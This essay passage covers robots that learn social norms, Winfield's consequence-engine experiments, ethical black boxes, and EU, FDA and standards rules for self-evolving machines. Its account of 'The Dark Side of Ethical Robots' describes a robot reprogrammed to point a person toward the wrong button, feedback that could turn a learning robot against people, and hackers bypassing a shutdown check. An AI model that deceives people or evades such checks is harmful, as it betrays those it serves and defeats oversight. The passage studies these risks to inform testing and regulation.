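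Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, built one part of such a combination. People write norms as short formal statements about roles, actions and objects, for example that a buyer gets the goods before paying. Their program links "buyer" to a particular robot and "pay" to one of its behaviours. It then checks the record of what the robot did and classes the norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. If the robot picks up the milk at step 3 and pays at step 7, it has fulfilled the norm. If it pays first, it has violated the norm. While it is holding milk it hasn't yet paid for, it has done neither.

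The robot's reward in reinforcement learning depends on these verdicts, so the same written norm both trains the robot and checks its behaviour. Because the norms refer to buyers and goods in general, people can reuse them in another shop. People still decide which norms hold, and the robot learns only how to comply with them. If they write a norm badly, the training and the check will share the mistake, so someone who didn't write the norms should design at least some of the tests.

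Arnold and Scheutz also discuss an objection from Coggins and Steinert, who doubt that robots should comply with norms at all, because compliance may entrench outdated or oppressive norms. Arnold and Scheutz answer that efforts to change a norm often rely on other norms. The objection matters in practice to an inspector, because a robot can pass every test of compliance with a ward's habit of talking over the heads of disabled patients. If asked, those patients are the people most likely to object to that entry in the norm base.

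### One line of code between helping and harming

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, builds robots that predict the consequences of their actions before they act. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "consequence engine" that estimates the likely results of each option and a governor that discards the less ethical ones. The three researchers also extended their verification method to check those choices. Winfield and a colleague then showed how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it helps.

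Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red robot stood in for a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct, while a blue robot had the correct answer. About once a second, the blue robot used the person's direction to work out which button she was heading for, and compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either one. It assumed she would go wherever it pointed.

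For each option, the robot predicted where both of them would end up and converted each position into a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre or more away scores almost 1. The person's score is q_h and the robot's is q_e. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that determined which score the robot maximised.

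| Robot | Maximises | When the person heads for the correct button | When she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q_e | Walks to the correct button itself | Walks to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from her loss. It needs the same ability to predict and influence her as the ethical robot, but its goal is reversed. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent this kind of misuse and that laws have to. They consider having a robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they don't match, but expect that determined designers or hackers would bypass this defence.

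Arnold and Scheutz reply that a person with bad intentions can exploit a robot without norms just as easily. That is true of a robot used as a battering ram, but less convincing for the button experiment, because a robot that can't predict what a person will do can't mislead her as reliably. The danger seems to come more from the predictions than from the norms. If someone reversed every entry in a simple norm base, the robot would do unpleasant things, such as entering without knocking, but not very dangerous ones.

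If feedback sets the weight a learning robot gives to a person's success, enough bad feedback could push that weight below zero without a malicious programmer or any change to the code. Two trials, one with the person heading for each button, are enough to distinguish the three robots, so testers could easily detect this fault by repeating both after every update. A real robot would have many more weights, though, and testers wouldn't know in advance which of them to check.

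In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka also proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and the internal states behind its decisions, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. If the robot learns norms, the box would also need to record each change to them, when it happened and who taught it. Otherwise investigators might learn that the robot ignored a patient's refusal but not that her son had trained it to. A recorder doesn't prevent the first accident, and one that runs in a bedroom or on a ward creates the same privacy problem as a camera. Sealing the records until there is an incident would reduce that problem.

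### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It is one of the few laws that deal directly with machines whose behaviour evolves. Its annexes put safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in the category with the strictest assessment, which an independent body carries out. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, this assessment covers only the learning system. The maker must also include in its own risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

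The phrase "self-evolving" could also be read to cover a network that learned before sale and was then frozen, so freezing a robot might not exempt its maker from the independent assessment.

Under the regulation, a later change counts as a substantial modification if the maker didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to have the machine assessed again. Lessons that the maker planned for don't require a new assessment, so the approval of a learning robot depends largely on how well the maker predicted what people would teach it. If a porter teaches a robot something nobody foresaw, such as waiting in front of a fire door, it would be odd to treat him as the manufacturer of a modified machine. The regulation may not cover every robot in the home, because many household appliances,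 including some with Wi-Fi, are excluded and come under other product laws.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate duties for high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amendment, only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

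Industry and unions disagree about how much testing should be required. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, claims in *AI omnibus* (2026) that ending double assessment saves a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, and complains that medical devices are still subject to two sets of rules. In *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes calls from some industry associations to put off AI-related assessments of machines for at least two more years. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

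Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as a substantial modification if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Article 43 isn't among the articles that the Commission must carry over to machinery, so a learning machine will apparently remain subject to the Machinery Regulation's own test of whether the maker foresaw the change. The articles that must be carried over do include those on keeping automatic logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Some robots may therefore have to carry something like Winfield's black box, though the logs needn't record who taught the robot its social norms.

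### Does any of this cover manners?

Most programs that learn social norms would fall outside the amended AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes functions that only assist users or add convenience. A program that learns how close a robot may pass a patient could fall within the definition. One that learns when to knock, or whether to repeat a drug's name in front of visitors, almost certainly doesn't, even though revealing the drug's name could do a patient more harm than a bruise.

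The Machinery Regulation has one requirement that resembles a social norm. Where relevant, makers must adapt self-evolving machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to tell operators what they are going to do and why. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) lists human-robot interaction among the subjects the regulation addresses. But this requirement is part of the ergonomics rules, which aim to reduce the operator's discomfort and stress. Operators are the people who install, run, clean or repair a machine, so a patient with a robot at her bedside doesn't count as one.

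The AI Act also restricts how robots can learn from people's emotions. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that infers from a nurse's frown that she is annoyed, and uses this as negative feedback, may fall under the ban. Spoken corrections and a thumbs-down button don't raise this problem.

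In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an approval route for medical devices that change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing each one, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The changes may be automatic and may differ from one hospital to the next.

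A plan of this kind would suit bounded learning well. A maker could specify that a robot may adjust how it measures patients' breathing on each ward, and that every new version must pass the same 3,000 recorded cases before it is installed. But the FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for its medical purpose. A robot that only carries linen and blood samples probably isn't a medical device, and the FDA has no test of politeness for devices that do qualify. A hospital could still borrow the format and ask a supplier to list which norms staff may change, how it will test the changes and when it will undo them.

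Standards bodies have gone a little further than legislators. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots that serve people, help them move or carry them. It addresses physical hazards such as collisions, instability and batteries, and harm from wrong decisions that a robot makes by itself. A robot could still meet the standard and be very unpleasant to deal with. The standard doesn't apply to toys, medical devices or military robots.

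BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers ethical harm. Designers who follow it look for hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot, assess the risk of each as they would for a physical hazard, and find ways to reduce it. A robot looking sad to get someone to take a pill would count as a problem under BS 8611 but not under ISO 13482. However, the guide sets no requirements that a robot could pass or fail, so a maker can't have a robot certified against it. A hospital or care home could make the guide binding by contract and require a new ethical risk assessment, with patients or residents among the assessors, whenever the robot's learned norms change.
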